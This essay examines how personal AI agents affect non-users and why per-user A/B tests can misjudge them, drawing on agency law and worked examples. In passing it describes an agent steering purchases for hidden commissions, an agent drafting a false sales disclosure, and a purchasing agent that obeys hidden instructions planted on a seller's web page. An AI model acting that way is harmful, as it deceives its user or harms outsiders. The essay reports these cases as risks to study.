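# Evaluating personal AI agents when advice to one user harms non-users

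## Why a test of users alone can give the wrong answer

A personal AI agent is an AI system that advises one person or acts on that person's behalf. It might answer email, keep a calendar, negotiate a price or suggest what to say to a sister after a quarrel. Developers usually judge such an agent by whether its users rate its answers highly, finish their work sooner or come back the next day. This is called per-user evaluation, and it is sensible as long as the agent affects only the user.

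*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that works for one manager and keeps reserving the few meeting rooms and the best time slots. The manager's week runs smoothly, while the rest of the team finds it harder to meet. The assistant may treat the colleagues' lost flexibility as part of the environment, so it can get in their way without anyone having designed it to.

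The manager here is the user, the person the agent serves. The colleagues are non-users. They do not operate the agent, but its advice, output or actions affect them. Their trouble finding a room is a spillover, meaning an effect, good or bad, of one person's use of the agent on another person's outcome. Spillovers tend to grow with the number of agents. One manager with a booking assistant causes minor inconvenience at most, but twenty can fill every room by Monday morning. The share of people in a group who have the agent is the group's saturation. Users experience spillovers too, because other users' agents affect them.

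### How an agent reaches people who do not use it

The simplest way an agent can harm a non-user is through its advice to the user. If someone asks an agent whether to confront a coworker and takes the advice, the coworker is affected without having seen the conversation. In other cases the agent's output goes straight to the non-user, as when an assistant writes to a colleague for information or bargains with a seller. An agent can also harm non-users without any communication, by taking something scarce like a meeting room. Information about a non-user can also enter the agent's context, the material that the model works from when it answers, as when a friend's messages are in the user's mailbox or a wearable assistant's microphone picks up a passer-by's voice.

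These routes can combine. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, a coding assistant suggests a change to shared infrastructure, the developer accepts it, and other developers' work breaks.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, surveyed the research on such cases up to September 2026. Theirs is a scoping review, which maps what a literature covers without pooling the results into one estimate. They screened 3,470 records and kept 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026 alone. In those studies they counted 118 "risk instances", each a traceable case in which an assistant built around one user came to involve another person and an identifiable risk followed. For 94 of the instances the study had evidence of its own, such as an experiment or interviews. The other 24 rested on conceptual argument. Chen and colleagues found five pathways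 by which other people become involved:

- **Shared use.** Several people use one assistant, such as a family with a single account or a group of friends planning a trip.
- **Cross-user interaction.** One person's assistant contacts, negotiates with or acts toward other people or their assistants.
- **Shared infrastructure.** Separate users' assistants draw on a common memory, database or cache. In one case two people ran the same application in separate sessions over a cache that did not tell them apart.
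- **Information.** The user's emails, photos and documents contain facts about other people.
- **Sensing.** Microphones and cameras pick up whoever is nearby.

One instance could involve several kinds of people, so the review has 123 assignments of actors to roles. Only 23 of these were for indirect involvement, 15 through sensing and 8 through information. That number is small partly because Chen and colleagues classify 41 recipients and interlocutors as "direct". These are people who got an assistant's message or negotiated with it. Most of them are non-users in the sense defined above, though some had assistants of their own. If all 41 count as non-users, then non-users make up 64 of the 123 assignments, or about half.

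As Chen and colleagues warn, none of these figures measures how often harm happens or how bad it is. They reflect what researchers have chosen to study, which leans toward privacy. Of the 118 instances, 52 concern information that passed from one person to another. The scheme has no separate pathway for a user who acts on advice away from the screen, or for agents that compete over something scarce. Both can cause harm without any leak or malfunction, and ordinary experiments handle them worst.

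### What an ordinary experiment assumes

To learn whether an agent saves time, a company would normally run an A/B test. It gives the agent to a random half of the participants and calculates the difference between the two halves' average times.

That subtraction relies on the idea of potential outcomes. Each person has two possible weeks, one with the agent and one without, and the difference between them is the agent's effect on that person. Nobody lives through both, so we can't observe the effect on any one individual. But random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so we can use the control half to estimate what the treated half's average week would have been like without the agent.

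This account gives each person exactly two potential outcomes, which is only correct if other people's assignments make no difference. Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, write the general case as y_i(z_i; z_−i). Here z_i is 1 if person i has the agent and 0 if not, and z_−i is the list of everyone else's assignments. The assumption of no interference is that

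y_i(z_i; z_−i) = y_i(z_i; z′_−i)

for any two lists z_−i and z′_−i. In words: keep one person's assignment fixed, reshuffle everybody else's, and that person's outcome stays the same. Interference is the failure of this condition for at least some people. (Statisticians often file the assumption under a longer name, the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA.) Once it fails, two potential outcomes per person are no longer enough. Ten people can have or lack an agent in 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and each of the ten could in principle have a different week under every one.

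Random assignment does not fix this. It makes the two halves of the building similar before anyone gets an agent, but advice to users can still affect the non-users who share the building with them. Vaccine researchers have long dealt with the same problem, because vaccinating one person can protect others. According to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, the assumption of no interference (that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome) usually fails for infectious diseases, and several of the effects that vaccine trials set out to measure exist because it fails.

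Coworkers' outcomes can also rise and fall together without interference. A server outage, for example, can hurt everyone's work on the same day even though nobody's agent has affected anyone else.

### An office with too few rooms

Take an office in which each person's hours saved per week, relative to a week when nobody has the agent, follow a simple rule:

hours saved = 2 × (1 if the person has the agent, 0 if not) − 3 × (saturation of the office)

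In this example, which uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, an agent saves its user two hours of scheduling a week. It also books rooms early and holds on to them, so everyone in the office, including users, loses time looking for somewhere to meet. When everyone has an agent, each person loses three hours a week this way.

The company runs its A/B test by giving the agent to half the office. Users score 2 − 3 × 0.5 = +0.5 hours a week, and non-users score 0 − 3 × 0.5 = −1.5. The difference of +2 looks like a clear success, and the users would agree, since each is half an hour better off than before. So the company gives everyone the agent, and each worker now scores 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. The score was 0 before the agent arrived, so full rollout leaves the average worker an hour a week worse off.

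| Saturation | Users | Non-users | Users minus non-users | Office average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 10% | +1.7 | −0.3 | +2 | −0.1 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 100% | −1 | – | – | −1 |

The test overstated the agent's benefit by 3 hours. The company needed to compare an office where everyone has the agent with one where nobody does, but the test included neither. Its users gained 0.5 hours in an office where half the people had the agent, whereas users lose 1 hour when everyone has it, so the users' result was 1.5 hours too high. Its non-users were supposed to show life without the agent, but they had already lost 1.5 hours to other people's agents, so their result was 1.5 hours too low. The two errors add up because the test subtracts the non-users' result from the users' result. *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification*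 (2018) describes the general fault as including "irrelevant" potential outcomes, which play no part in defining the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

At any saturation s, the test computes (2 − 3s) − (0 − 3s) = 2, because the loss from crowded rooms appears in both terms and cancels. A smaller pilot therefore doesn't help. At 10% saturation the result is still +2, with 2.7 hours of the error now on the users' side and 0.3 on the non-users'. A larger sample doesn't help either, since it only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number.

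Three quantities need separate names, and the office supplies a value for each.

- The **direct effect** is the difference in outcome between having and not having the agent at a fixed saturation. At 50% it is 0.5 − (−1.5) = +2.
- The **spillover effect** is the change in a non-user's outcome when saturation rises from zero to a given level. At 50% it is −1.5 − 0 = −1.5. For the last holdout in a large office it is close to −3.
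- The **full-rollout effect** is the average outcome if everyone has the agent minus the average if nobody has it: −1 − 0 = −1.

The full-rollout effect equals the direct effect plus the spillover effect at full saturation, 2 − 3 = −1. The A/B test measured the direct effect correctly, and the mistake was to read that number as a forecast of full rollout. Without interference, this reading would have been harmless, because the spillover effect would be zero and the direct and full-rollout effects would be equal, as *Detecting Treatment Interference under the K-Nearest-Neighbors Interference Model* (2022) sets out. The terms differ between fields. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) splits a "total" effect into the sum of a "direct" and an "indirect" effect, while people who run experiments on online platforms often call the full-rollout effect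 the "global treatment effect".

The office example may be simpler than a real group because its direct effect is 2 at every saturation. If an agent's only value were in getting its user a room before other people, that value would fall as more of them got agents, and a direct effect would mean little unless it was reported with the saturation.

People's choices would not reveal the problem either. In an office of 20, one more adopter raises saturation by a twentieth, and every worker loses 0.15 hours as a result. The adopter still gains 1.85 hours overall, but the other 19 lose 2.85 hours between them, so the office loses an hour in total. Each worker gains by adopting, whatever the others do, and once everyone has adopted, anyone who gives up the agent while the others keep it loses 1.85 hours. An agent can therefore have strong demand and loyal users even if it leaves everyone worse off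 than before.

### The same error in real experiments

A cash experiment in Kenya, which Aronow and colleagues discuss, had results much like those in the invented office. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro picked villages at random and gave about $400 to a random half of the households in each. Three years later, the recipients were consuming $235 a month and their neighbours who got nothing were consuming $188. A comparison within those villages alone would have suggested that the cash raised consumption by $47. But households in control villages, where nobody received anything, consumed $217. Compared with them, the recipients consumed $18 more and the neighbours $29 less, and the average in the treated villages, $211, was about the same as in the control villages. The neighbours' loss is visible only because the experiment randomized whole villages as well as households. But the experiment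 covered only one saturation, 50%, and Aronow and colleagues point out that it may not directly show what would happen if every household got the money.

Online marketplaces have the same scarcity as the meeting rooms, since a guest who books a flat removes it from everyone else's search. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) found that interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the estimated effect in a test of guest fees on Airbnb. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) recounts that Thomas Blake and Dominic Coey studied an email campaign on eBay and concluded that ignoring interference made the estimate about twice as large as it should have been.

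Bias can reverse the sign of an estimate, not just account for a third or a half of it. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) shows that when a firm tests a higher price on some of its products, buyers can switch to the products that kept the old price. The test's estimate can then be negative on average even though raising every price would have a positive effect.

How much this matters depends on the decision. In *When Does Interference Matter?*, Johari, Li and colleagues (2024) model a platform with a limited stock of listings. They defend the ordinary A/B test for changes that push customers' booking probability in the same direction however many listings are left. For such changes, the test overstates the effect, but its rate of false alarms stays at the promised level. It also detects real effects more often than a test built on an unbiased estimate, because removing the bias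 adds so much noise. A company that only wants to know whether to launch may therefore be better off using the ordinary test. Johari and colleagues don't extend this advice to cases where the size of the effect matters, such as weighing a benefit against the cost of deployment. They also exclude changes that help in some states of the market and hurt in others, because the ordinary test can then do arbitrarily badly.

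This result offers little reassurance about the office. Johari and colleagues count bookings, and in their model competition for listings shrinks the gain in bookings without turning it into a loss. In the office, the agents take more time from other people than they save their users, and comparing users with non-users cannot show which amount is larger. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) makes the general point that a treatment with a positive direct effect can still be not worth adopting as a programme, and that estimating the spillover on people who go without it shows whether this may be the case.

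### Spillovers that help

The definitions also allow for spillovers that help people. Suppose the agent also released rooms its user no longer needed, so everyone's week got easier as more people used the agent. The rule might then be 2 × (has the agent) + 1 × (saturation). At 50% saturation, users score +2.5 and non-users +0.5. The A/B test again gives +2, but full rollout is now worth +3, so the test understates the benefit by an hour. A company with a high bar for launching might therefore drop a product it should have kept.

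*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which something like this may have happened. Groups of three traded coloured chips whose value to each player was private. In one version of the game, players could hand any of their turns to an AI delegate that made and answered offers for them. Players in groups with no AI earned on average 0.179 of the best total the game allowed. In groups with the delegate, players who never used it for a proposal earned 0.218, or 21.6% more, and players who did earned 0.201. Comparing users with non-users in those games would therefore have put the delegate's effect slightly below zero, even though both did better than players without AI.

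The evidence for a spillover here is weak. The p-value for the non-users' gain was 0.054, and 0.16 after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. Players also chose whether to delegate, so those who declined may have been better bargainers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this explains at least part of the gain, because non-users gained nothing in another version of the game, where the AI only gave advice but its accepted offers were about as good.

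A larger study, without random assignment, looked at academic publishing. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) identified researchers in the social and behavioural sciences whose titles and abstracts took on vocabulary typical of AI-assisted text after ChatGPT's release. By 2025 their output had risen 72% relative to similar researchers whose wording had not shifted. But some researchers in the comparison group write papers with AI users and may get cleaner drafts and faster revisions from them, which would raise the group's output and make the measured gap too small. The estimate rose when Filimonovic and colleagues dropped comparison researchers who had written with an AI user. They call this result only suggestive, because dropping those researchers also changes the makeup of the comparison group.

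Few studies of AI assistance are designed to detect effects in either direction. Zhu and colleagues observe that virtually all the experimental evidence on people working with AI comes from tasks with one user and one system, where the outcome depends only on that pair. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists spillovers within teams or classes among the threats to a valid trial, and finds that existing frameworks neglect them. Part of what it covers is a different problem, in which control participants quietly use an AI model anyway and so become users themselves. For spillovers, it mainly recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people affect one another. In an office, that could mean assigning whole teams to have the agent or go without.

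## The case for an agent that answers only to its user

One could argue that the booking agents in the crowded office did nothing wrong. Each one improved its user's week, and it is the company's job to decide who may hold a room and for how long. On this view, a personal AI agent should pursue its user's interests within the law and leave other people's interests to those people, their own agents and the courts.

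Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* asks for assurances that an agent "serves the users' interests above all", ahead of the sellers and companies it deals with. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the British funding agency ARIA, imagines agents as "our faithful representatives". Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, describes the agent as a "tireless, personal advocate" in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

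Supporters put limits on an agent's loyalty to its user. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) proposes training agents to be loyal to the user "except when the actions violate the law". The disagreement is therefore mostly about lawful conduct that harms someone else.

### Divided loyalty

If an agent may serve interests other than its user's, companies have a reason to pay for influence over it. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and never learns that it was available for $25 less. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the benefit of the principal (the person they represent). *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform)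 Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) discusses the same danger, using the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose goals quietly shape what the agent does.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives Amazon's shopping agent as a real case. The agent recommends and buys products using a customer's purchase history, and Amazon does not tell customers how it weighs its own products against alternatives. This is evidence that Amazon has an incentive to steer customers, but not that it has done so.

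Users have little legal protection against such steering. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that a conversational agent currently has no legal duty to put its user's interests first (a fiduciary duty). The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of leading AI models and found none that expressly accepted a duty of loyalty.

Hidden commissions are a good reason to keep a seller's interests out of the agent's choices, but less obviously a reason to keep out a sister's or a coworker's, since neither of them pays the developer. Riedl and Desai give a second example that better supports undivided loyalty. An agent buys a more expensive phonograph because the seller has pledged to help end animal cruelty, a value the agent acquired in training. To the user, this looks the same as the commission case, because the price is higher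 and the reason is hidden. A developer whose agent may trade the user's interests against other people's therefore has an excuse for almost any steering, whereas undivided loyalty is easier to check. This is probably the best argument for the view, though it works better against open-ended discretion than against narrow, published limits, such as a cap on how many rooms an agent may hold at once.

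### Agent advocates and a legal duty of loyalty

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want developers to build "agent advocates", which users control and which "act exclusively in their interests". By default, they expect "platform agents" that serve the companies already dominating search, shopping and social media. An agent advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could block tracking, combine feeds from several networks and make it easier to leave a service. They think agent advocates will require public investment in open models and computing power, rules that stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents, and common technical standards.

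They also propose two institutions to protect outsiders. Credentials would link each agent to a person or company who can answer for its actions. Clearinghouses would process agents' transactions, much as payment networks process card purchases, and would check for fraud and collusion and limit harm to others. Because these institutions would address spillovers, the agent could stay loyal to its user.

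Kapoor and colleagues concede that agent advocates do not address collective action problems, in which individually sensible choices add up to a bad result. They still call advocates a "pareto improvement", meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses, given suitable safety and governance frameworks. But they are comparing advocates with a future of platform agents. In the office, twenty perfectly loyal agents leave everyone worse off than they would be with no agents at all.

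Genasci Smith and colleagues place the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment. They list four obligations:

- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Do not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
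- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because a user may never see the options the agent passed over. They want Congress to create the duty, starting with sectors such as health care and finance, and to limit it to tasks the user has delegated. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

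All four obligations protect the user. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) likewise starts from what agents owe the people and businesses they act for. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) derives developers' duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour from their control over systems that people come to rely on. Developers owe these duties to specific users, and the paper leaves open what should happen when users' interests conflict. In the office, for example, all twenty workers may end up with the same company's agent. The company cannot get each of them the same room on Monday morning, and if it considers what would be best for all twenty together, it is already counting spillovers.

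### Lawyers and doctors

People already rely on advisers who take their side. Charles Fried's 1976 article *The Lawyer as Friend* compares a lawyer to a "special purpose friend". In a passage quoted in *Kennedy Tribute for Fried* (2025), Fried argues that justice is not everything, and that people may reserve some of their concern for whomever they choose, as they do with friends. Few people would confide in a lawyer who might decide mid-case that the other side deserved to win. If an agent might turn against its user in a similar way, users would have reason to tell it less, and its advice would get worse.

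Genasci Smith and colleagues also make this comparison, but they claim only that a doctor must put a patient's welfare above personal gain and a lawyer must put a client's interests above the lawyer's own. This duty rules out self-dealing but does not specify what the adviser owes other people.

A lawyer's one-sidedness also depends on the setting. Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* allow a lawyer to be a zealous advocate and to assume that justice is being done "when an opposing party is well represented". A court case also has a judge who hears both sides. When an agent helps someone write an angry message to a former partner, the partner has no advocate in the conversation and nobody rules on the result.

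Even in court, lawyers have some duties to people other than their clients. The rules listed in *Matter of Arkansas Bar Ass'n* cover truthfulness to others, dealings with people who have no lawyer, and respect for the rights of third persons. *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers* describes numerous doctrines that limit zealous advocacy to protect non-clients or the public. It also raises the question of whether other people's interests limit the duty of loyalty from outside or help define the duty itself. Doctors must report certain infectious diseases whether or not the patient agrees. The comparison with these professions therefore supports an agent that takes its user's side but has some fixed duties to other people.

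Human advisers can also be penalised for helping a client deceive others. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a house seller who tells an estate agent to keep quiet about a crack. The estate agent refuses for fear of a lawsuit and a lost licence, but an AI agent without safeguards drafts the false disclosure. The paper borrows the term "AI henchmen" for agents that obey like this. It also argues that no AI agent can be loyal only to its user anyway, because the companies that train, host and adapt a model all impose rules on it before the user types anything.

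### One side of the story

Suppose a user asks whether to confront a coworker for taking credit for a report. The agent has only the user's account and perhaps some emails. It may be wrong about who wrote the report, and is even more likely to be wrong about how much a confrontation would hurt the coworker. Krier revives the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a central planner cannot have the detailed knowledge that individuals have of their own circumstances. The same limit applies to an agent that tries to judge an absent person's welfare. If it guesses wrong, the user may get worse advice and the coworker may be no better off.

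An agent that weighed everyone's welfare would also have to withhold or dilute some help that its user is entitled to. If a woman wants to leave her husband, her decision may cause him great distress, but most people would object to an agent that gave her weaker advice for that reason. Kapoor and colleagues worry that developers could use guardrails to control in detail what people do online, whether or not the rules behind those guardrails are legitimate.

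An agent would need more information about absent people to make better judgements about them, and they haven't agreed to provide it. An agent acting on a duty to coworkers might read their messages more closely or keep notes on their moods. Genasci Smith and colleagues would instead limit agents to the data and access that the user's instruction requires.

These are good reasons to distrust an agent that tries to add up everybody's happiness, but weaker reasons to give other people's interests no weight at all. An agent can point out that it has heard only one side, or suggest asking the coworker what happened, without collecting data on anyone. In other cases the agent already has the facts. A booking agent, for example, has access to the calendar and to the list of rooms it is holding empty. A developer could also run an experiment to measure an agent's average effect on non-users without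 having the agent profile individuals. The argument from ignorance applies much more to what an agent should weigh during a conversation than to what its developer should measure.

### If everyone had an agent

Krier proposes using more agents to address spillovers. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal that left both better off. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating and enforcing the deal are costly. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce these costs. In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent then either pays or picks another route.

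In the office of 20, for example, the first adopter gains 1.85 hours a week, while the other 19 workers lose 0.15 hours each, or 2.85 in total. Suppose those 19 have agents that only bargain and take up no rooms. Each could offer the first worker a favour worth 0.1 hours in return for not adopting, for a total of 1.9. That worker would do slightly better by accepting, and each colleague would give up 0.1 hours instead of losing 0.15.

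Now suppose only 10 of the 19 have an agent to bargain for them. Those 10 would lose 1.5 hours in total, so they will not offer the 1.85 hours the adopter would need. The deal fails, even though the office as a whole still loses an hour. At least 13 of the 19 must take part for a bargain to be possible.

The colleagues in this example also have to pay to keep what they already had. If they had a right to the rooms, the adopter would need to compensate them for 2.85 hours and would not bother. Krier accepts that bargaining cannot settle who initially holds which rights, and that wealth affects what people can bid. He leaves those initial rights to existing law and democratic politics.

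A spouse or classmate may have no agent, and even one who does cannot bargain over a conversation they don't know about. For people without agents, Krier suggests vouchers or a "right to an agent". He would aim generous credits at matters such as democratic decisions and health care, not disputes over garage parking, which are closer to the everyday frictions at issue here. He also considers a general allowance that people could spend as they like. Universal access would not make the agents equal. Stocker and Lehr ask whose bots would be better, and whether an arms race would favour people with more money, data and skill. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal ability. That could work in a market, but it is hard to see how it would work between spouses.

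### Law, liability and fixed prohibitions

If the agent does not weigh a third party's interests, the law has to protect them. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, does this in several ways. Riedl and Desai explain three of them:

- **Disclosure.** If an agent has authority and reveals whom it represents, the contract is between that principal and the third party. If it hides the principal, the third party can hold the agent to the deal.
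- **Apparent authority.** If a principal lets someone appear to have authority, for example by giving them a senior job title, third parties can rely on it even if the principal never granted that authority.
- **Warranty of authority.** A third party who loses money because an agent exceeded its authority can sue the agent.

*Agents Aren't Agents* adds that human agents are personally liable for their negligence or fraud even when they act within their authority, and that the principal may be liable too.

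An AI agent cannot pay damages, so a person or company has to. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recounts a proposal by the legal scholar Lior for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, by analogy with employers who answer for their employees. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two other routes: product liability for defective design, and unjust enrichment, which lets courts take away profits a company made unfairly at others' expense. It also notes that no established doctrine covers failures of autonomous agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues want verifiable identifiers, so that a bank or shop can check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised.

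Prohibitions can work before any harm occurs. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to build "Law-Following AIs" that refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. AI developers' published rules for their models set further limits.

These protections fit some third parties much better than others. Agency law mainly concerns people who deal with the agent, such as a seller. A worker who finds every room taken has not dealt with anyone's agent and would need some other legal claim, but booking an available room is not normally a legal wrong.

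The harm may also be too small to sue over. In the office, each colleague loses nine minutes a week because of one adopter. Once twenty people have agents, someone without a room may not know whose agent took it. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough even for users, because steering is hard to see and each person's loss is usually minor. Non-users are in an even weaker position because they may not know that an agent was involved. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that if someone does sue, responsibility may be spread across data suppliers, model trainers, hosts and app developers. Companies worried about liability may also discard the logs that would show what happened.

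In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and policy sources about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only 2 clearly showed a way to repair a mistaken action, and only 1 clearly showed a way for a user or another affected person to challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, a right to compensation is of limited use to someone who can't find out what the agent did or whom to ask about it.

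### The kind of evaluation this view supports

The loyalty argument supports per-user evaluation, but it gives little support to satisfaction ratings. The buyer who paid $450 may be delighted, and users often prefer advice that flatters them. A proper loyalty test has to compare the agent's actions with the user's instructions and with the options the user never saw.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) does something like this for agents that bargain on a person's behalf. It checks a log of each negotiation against five duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience to the authority granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches a deal within the user's limits when one is possible, makes no deal otherwise, and does not breach loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The benchmark reports candour separately, so a dishonest agent could still achieve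 faithful success. Supporters of this view accept that an agent should not break the law or deceive outsiders, so an evaluation that reflects their view would also have to fail agents that do either.

With those additions, every booking agent in the office could still pass, even though full rollout leaves every user worse off than before. This result in a trial of real agents would count against the view by its own standard, because the harm would fall on users. Large losses to non-users would also count against it, especially if they continued after those people had their own agents and a realistic way to complain. A defender could reply that the company should limit bookings rather than change the agents. A trial could test that by giving agents to several offices and imposing the limit in only some.

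## The case for counting the people an agent affects

A user who dislikes an agent's advice can ignore it, complain or switch to another product, but a coworker harmed by that advice can do none of these things. Yang and colleagues describe such people as bystanders who never consented to the agent's effects on them. They can't switch the agent off, and the harm to them doesn't show up in the figures developers watch, such as ratings and return visits. Developers are under pressure to fix bad service because users leave, but they face no similar pressure when an agent serves its users well while harming other people.

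Economists call this kind of harmful spillover a negative externality. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that aligning one agent with one person is "too narrow" a goal because it ignores such harms. For example, an agent running an online shop might set unfair prices or stock environmentally damaging products because that is good for business.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) point out that agents can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. In their invented example, a seller's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival as unavailable. A purchasing agent follows them and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one.

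Repetition also makes small harms matter. If an agent has ten million users and each one's use of it takes one minute a week from someone else, the total loss is about 167,000 hours a week, even though nobody would complain about losing a minute. Benefits add up in the same way, so the net effect could still be positive.

The harms also depend on whether people act on the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants either discussed a decision affecting others with a chatbot or another participant, or had no discussion. They preferred the AI advice, but neither kind changed what they did when real rewards were at stake. However, the paper also describes earlier research in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI model. Anyone who multiplies a small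 harm per user by millions of users therefore needs evidence that the harm occurs.

### How good advice for each can be bad for both

Suppose two coworkers, Ana and Ben, take over each other's work every week. Each has a spare hour, which they can spend writing handover notes or keep for their own work. An hour spent on notes saves the pair 1.5 hours later, 0.75 hours each. An hour kept is worth one hour to the person who keeps it. The table shows the value to each person, in hours.

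| | Ben writes notes | Ben keeps his hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana writes notes** | Ana 1.5, Ben 1.5 | Ana 0.75, Ben 1.75 |
| **Ana keeps her hour** | Ana 1.75, Ben 0.75 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gains 0.25 hours by keeping her hour. An agent that considers only her week will advise her to keep it, and Ben's agent will advise him to do the same. If both follow the advice, they get 1 hour each instead of the 1.5 they would each get if neither did. Following the advice gains each user 0.25 hours but takes 0.75 from the other person. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the crowded office, agents competed for rooms, but here the harm comes entirely through advice.

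The numbers follow a standard formula used by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each of n players receives

n_c × k / n + (1 if the player keeps their contribution, 0 if not),

where n_c is the number of players who contribute and k is the factor by which contributions grow. With two players, someone who contributes gives up 1 and gets back k/2, so keeping is better for each player when k is below 2. Both do better by contributing when k is above 1. The example uses k = 1.5.

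A loyal agent with some foresight might still tell Ana to write the notes, because Ben could stop writing his if she stops. Willis and colleagues asked three AI models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for 20-round games of this kind. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever set-up earned more. On a scale from the worst possible group total (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four ended up between 57% and 91%, depending on the game. Groups of 64 ended up between 4% and 23%, and most users had switched to selfish strategies.

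Two coworkers may therefore resolve a conflict themselves, but dozens of strangers sharing a resource probably won't. The simulated players were anonymous, could not talk and had only two possible moves, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to behaviour in a real office. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) shows that greedy behaviour can also emerge without anyone asking for it, simply because separate agents each learn to maximise their own reward.

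Sometimes the people with agents are the ones who lose. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran a game in which players chose between two roads. Similar agents crowded onto one road, and people increasingly took the other. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. A test that measured only harm to non-users would have missed the agents' longer journeys. Ezaki and colleagues recommend that evaluations report who is made worse off.

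### Who should do the counting

In one version of this view, the agent itself would weigh non-users' interests. When Ana asks about her spare hour, her agent would consider what Ben could lose. Kolt, who also co-wrote the proposal for agent advocates, takes roughly this position. He rejects "single-minded loyalty" as the goal and wants agents to promote a wider range of interests. He points out that the law already handles divided duties, such as when a trustee must treat several beneficiaries impartially. But a trustee owes a duty to every beneficiary, and Ben has no such relationship with Ana's agent. Yang and colleagues also warn that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. In their early simulations, an assistant that gave a bystander equal weight achieved significantly less for its user.

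In the other version, the agent stays loyal to its user, and its developer or the organisation that deploys it counts the effects on other people. An employer could run a trial, measure what happens to people in Ben's position and change the product if they lose too much, for example by having the agent suggest talking to a coworker before dropping a shared task. Yang and colleagues' simulations give this approach some support. How often the bystander lost out depended heavily on which of two user-centred goals the assistant had learned, even though neither goal gave the bystander any weight. A developer who measured the harm could therefore sometimes choose a safer design while keeping the agent loyal to its user.

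This second version avoids most of the objections in the case for loyalty, but a trial measures averages and can't stop one cruel message. Someone also needs a reason to run the trial. An employer has one, since Ana and Ben both work there. A company selling an agent to one member of a family has much less reason to find out how the others are doing, so outside researchers or regulators might have to run the trial instead.

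### Which effects count as harm

Both versions need a definition of harm. *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026) uses a common one from philosophy, that people are harmed when something sets back their interests. By that definition alone, whoever wins a job harms the runner-up, so it helps to separate four kinds of effect.

| Effect | Example | Combined outcome for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | My agent wins me the job you wanted | Roughly unchanged |
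| Net loss | Everyone's application letter is polished, so letters tell employers less | Falls |
| Shifted burden | A colleague has to repair the draft my agent wrote | Can rise or fall |
| Violated right | My agent discloses private facts about you | May not change at all |

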